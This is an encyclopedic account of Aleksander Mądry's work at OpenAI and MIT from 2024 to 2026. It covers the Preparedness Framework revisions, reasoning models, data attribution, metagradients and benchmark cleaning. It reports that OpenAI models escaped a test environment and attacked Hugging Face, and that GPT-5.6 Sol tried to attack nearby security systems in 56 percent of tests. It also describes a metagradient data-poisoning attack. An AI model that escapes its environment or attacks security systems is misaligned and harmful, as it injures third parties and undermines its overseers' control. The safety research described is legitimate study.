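In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded Superalignment after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on critical decisions. According to the newsletter Obsolete, its first members were Altman, other directors and five senior employees: Mądry, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Matt Knight and Pachocki, who was by then chief scientist.

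About two months later, OpenAI moved Mądry out of Preparedness. It told employees in mid-July that he would take on a "bigger role within the research organization" and do fundamental work on reasoning. Stephanie Palazzolo first reported the move in The Information the following week. A person who had seen the announcement told her that the new job appeared much less prominent than the old one.

Kaur and Biswas reported in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* that Altman had responded on X that Mądry was working on a "very important research project". OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work, according to *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. A former senior employee was more alarmed and later told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person at OpenAI with both a safety job and any real power.

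These accounts are compatible, since Mądry could have more influence on research and less public prominence while safety still lost a powerful advocate. Several reports noted that Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety less than a week after the move. Because the letter came afterward, it is unlikely to have caused the move.

Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, a change Altman described as part of "unifying our safety work". Patwardhan handled much of the team's day-to-day management.

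### The Framework after Mądry

OpenAI revised the Framework in April 2025. *Preparedness Framework v2* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. This leaves more to judgment than the first version, which required a second rating of Medium before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-wrote the biological study, was happy to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that it had dropped its promise to test models given extra training in dangerous subjects. Such testing had been part of the first step in Mądry's procedure.

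The Framework remained voluntary, although EU law has required leading AI developers to have some policy of this kind since August 2025. OpenAI had also promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, as Fortune noted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

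That promise became relevant in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that a different model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

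OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It was the first model to receive the rating in any category. The threshold was lower than in 2023, when a model could qualify in one of two ways. The first was to find and exploit flaws across "all software projects", but by 2026 a model only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second, inventing and carrying out a new attack given only a goal, had hardly changed.

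OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and held back its largest training runs for future versions until August 28. It also tested whether models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released it on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview* (2026) describes the main risks. The first Framework would have allowed the release only if the second round of tests had rated the model Medium or lower with its safeguards on.

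Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Candela stepped down in spring 2025 to become, in his words, "an intern" on a healthcare team, and OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread preparedness work across several teams. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic in February 2026.

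In August 2026, after Mądry had left the company, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The spokesperson also said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

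Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams now had responsibility for the separate risks, or that Scandinaro had moved to studying AI that improves itself. They disagreed over whether this still amounted to a Preparedness team. TNW noted that the arrangement puts risk specialists closer to the engineers who build the models but leaves no single team with a view of all the risks. Under Mądry, one team had assessed all four categories together and reported on them every month.

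## Reasoning Research, Departure and Return to OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

### Reasoning research

OpenAI had been working on reasoning for at least a year when Mądry moved to that research in July 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him the approach would scale. He and Szymon Sidor spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry all resigned on the same night in November 2023.

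An ordinary language model starts writing its answer immediately, so an early mistake tends to spoil what follows. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps first. Broadly, developers train it by letting it attempt a problem many times, checking the final answers, and making the steps that led to correct ones more likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at dividing a task into parts, detecting its errors and trying another approach. It also does better when it has more time before answering.

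OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 qualifying exams for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. The preview came out less than two months after Mądry's move, so he is unlikely to have shaped it much in his new job. The dblp bibliography lists him as an author of o1's system card, the report on its safety tests, along with Tsipras, Leclerc and Hadi Salman, who had all worked with him at MIT. His authorship may reflect his time running Preparedness while OpenAI was developing the model. His part in later reasoning models is hard to judge because OpenAI credits them to very large teams.

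One piece of his Preparedness work also appeared after the move. *MLE-bench*, an October 2024 paper by Jun Shern Chan and colleagues, with Mądry as the last author, tested whether AI agents could do machine-learning engineering, an ability relevant to the Framework's autonomy category. The researchers used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a given set of data. An agent received the data and instructions and usually had 24 hours to produce its predictions. The researchers compared its score with those of the original competitors.

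The best agent combined o1-preview with a program that organized its attempts and kept improving the most promising ones. It earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9 percent of the competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1 percent when the best of eight separate attempts counted. GPT-4o with the same program earned a medal in 8.7 percent with one attempt. Because people discuss old Kaggle competitions online, the models might have memorized solutions. To test this, the researchers rewrote the competition descriptions to make them harder to recognize, and the scores barely changed.

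In March 2025, Mądry co-authored an OpenAI paper with Pachocki and others on monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior. By June, he was also working on OpenAI's enterprise business, which sells AI to companies, according to The Information.

### MadryLab during his leave

Mądry's group at MIT kept publishing while he was at OpenAI, and much of its work applied data attribution in new ways. *ContextCite* (2024), by Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Harshay Shah, Kristian Georgiev and Mądry, traces a model's answer to the text it reads when answering, rather than to its training data. If a chatbot answers a question about a 30-sentence article, ContextCite removes a random selection of the sentences and measures how likely the chatbot still is to give the same answer. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a simple formula that assigns a weight to each sentence. Most weights are zero, and the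 largest identify the sentences that the answer depended on.

This method resembles the datamodels of 2022 but takes far less computation because nobody has to train a new network for each random selection. It differs from asking a chatbot for its sources, since a chatbot can cite a sentence that supports its answer but did not influence it. The group used the method to check answers, cut irrelevant text and find malicious instructions hidden in a document.

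Another project used attribution to choose training data. Developers of language models usually prefer web pages that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Engstrom, Axel Feldmann and Mądry found in *DsDm* (2024) that this could work no better than choosing pages at random, and could even work worse. They instead estimated how much each piece of text would help a model with a set of target tasks, and kept the most helpful text. Models trained on this text did about as well as models trained with twice as much computation on data chosen by the usual methods.

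### Differentiating through a training run

These methods estimate how a change to the training data would affect the finished model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), by Engstrom, Ilyas, Benjamin Chen, Feldmann, William Moses and Mądry, calculates the exact effect of a very small change. Ordinary training uses a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. A metagradient measures how the finished model's error would change if a choice about the training changed slightly, such as the weight given to one example. If z stands for those choices, A(z) for the trained model and φ for its error on a test, the metagradient is the derivative of φ(A(z)) with respect to z.

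A model with one parameter illustrates the calculation. The parameter starts at 0, which is also the correct value. One training example has a target of 0, and a mislabeled one has a target of 4. At each step, the target minus the parameter is multiplied by the example's weight, and the parameter changes by a quarter of the sum over both examples. If both weights are 1, the parameter moves to 1 and then to 1.5.

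If the mislabeled example's weight rises from 1 to 1 + w, where w is tiny, the first step ends at 1 + w. In the second step, half of that extra w disappears because both examples pull the parameter back towards their targets, but the heavier weight adds another 0.75w. The final value is therefore about 1.5 + 1.25w. The same calculation for the correct example gives 1.5 − 0.25w. More weight on the mislabeled example makes the result worse and more weight on the correct one improves it, so the next training run should shift weight to the correct example. Metagradient descent repeats this cycle of training, calculating the metagradient and adjusting the choices.

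Following each change forwards like this would take a separate calculation for every training example. Working backwards from the final error gives all the derivatives at once, as in ordinary training, but it requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order. For a model with a billion parameters, one state takes about 12 gigabytes with a common training method, so storing 10,000 of them would take about 120 terabytes.

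The group's algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them. For 10,000 steps, it could save every thousandth state. To work backwards through the last thousand steps, it reruns them and saves every hundredth state. It then reruns the last hundred, saving every tenth state, and the last ten, saving every state. This method keeps about 40 states at a time and requires roughly three extra passes through training. Each rerun has to reproduce the original exactly, including the order of the data and any random choices.

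If the outcome of training jumps erratically when the data change a little, even an exact derivative is almost useless for predicting the effect of a slightly larger change. The researchers therefore devised a measure of how smoothly the outcome responds, and used it to pick versions of the training procedure that respond more smoothly. Making the network wider helped, for example. Some of these changes to the procedure slightly reduced accuracy.

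The method did well at selecting data, both for models that link images with text and for fine-tuning language models. Its most striking result was in data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with part of the training set so that the finished model performs badly. By altering a few percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, the group cut a network's accuracy on normal test images from 92 percent to about 78 percent. The best earlier attack they tested cut it by less than one point. The method's schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also about as good as one found by trying many combinations.

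The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Each adjustment takes a full training run and several reruns, which is acceptable for a small network but very demanding for a leading language model. Ilyas and Engstrom soon applied metagradients to data attribution in *MAGIC* (2025), which predicts the effect of removing training examples much more accurately than earlier methods, including TRAK.

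### Cleaning the benchmarks

Joshua Vendrow, Edward Vendrow, Sara Beery and Mądry returned to an older concern of the group in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). When the best models score about 95 percent on a test, developers tend to treat it as solved and move on to a harder one. The remaining errors could be mistakes by the models or the result of wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions, and a business that relies on a model for simple tasks needs to know which they are.

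The researchers took questions from 15 popular benchmarks, covering subjects such as arithmetic, logic and reading comprehension. They ran several leading models on each question and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. Checking only these questions saved a lot of labor, but it could not catch a wrong answer key that every model happened to agree with. They corrected the bad answer keys they found, discarded questions without a clear answer, and called the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks.

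Leading models still made mistakes on the cleaned tests, even on elementary-school word problems. Some mistakes followed patterns. Several models tended to name the first event when asked which of two events in a passage happened second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number, particularly when that number was prime.

In a follow-up the next month, the same four researchers cleaned the whole test set of GSM8K, a widely used collection of 1,319 school math problems. Models disagreed with the answer key on 219 of them. The researchers discarded 110, corrected the answers to 10 and confirmed the other 99. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and Llama 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, each made 45 errors on the original test. On the cleaned test, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. Most of their recorded errors on the original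 test came from bad questions, which made two quite different models look equally reliable.

### Departure

Mądry announced on May 21, 2026, that he was leaving OpenAI. He planned a new venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report in The Verge. He had addressed a related subject, the AI supply chain, in his 2023 testimony to Congress. There is no public sign that he launched the venture before returning to OpenAI.

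The summary also states that OpenAI had moved him to reasoning "last summer", which would mean 2025. That is a year too late, because Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024) appeared in July 2024. He had therefore spent nearly two years in research after Preparedness, longer than he had spent running that team.

### Return

In October 2026, after about five months away, Mądry announced on X that he was returning to OpenAI, and wrote that his departure had turned out to be more like a sabbatical. *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (Duran San Juan, 2026) gives his reasons in Spanish translation. When he left, he had felt that making AI more useful to people mattered most. Since then, he wrote, AI progress had entered a different regime, in which solving the safety problems of increasingly capable systems had to become a central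 priority.

He does not name a particular event in the passages quoted from his post, but during his absence OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and rated Astra Critical. However much these events influenced him, he was reversing the order of priorities he had described for May.

Pachocki replied that he had asked Mądry to come back and work with him on questions about the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should influence OpenAI's strategy, and that he valued Mądry's judgment. Altman thanked Mądry for taking this on, and wrote that the safety challenges on the way to superintelligence were immense and that Mądry had excellent skills for them.

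Pachocki's September essay gives some idea of what these questions might be. It calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and includes a section on pacing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Mądry's new assignment is broader than Preparedness was, since Pachocki wanted help deciding how fast the company should move and what it should plan for. But it may carry less formal power than Mądry had under the first Framework. The posts that Duran San Juan quotes mention no team, title or authority over releases, and La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports only that he would work alongside Pachocki.

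His position at MIT is also unclear. In August 2026 his homepage, *Aleksander Mądry*, still described him as the Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing, spending his leave from MIT at OpenAI. He had left OpenAI three months earlier, so the page was evidently out of date, and it does not show whether he had since returned to MIT or whether the university extended his leave in October. The last course it lists is an algorithms class from spring 2023.
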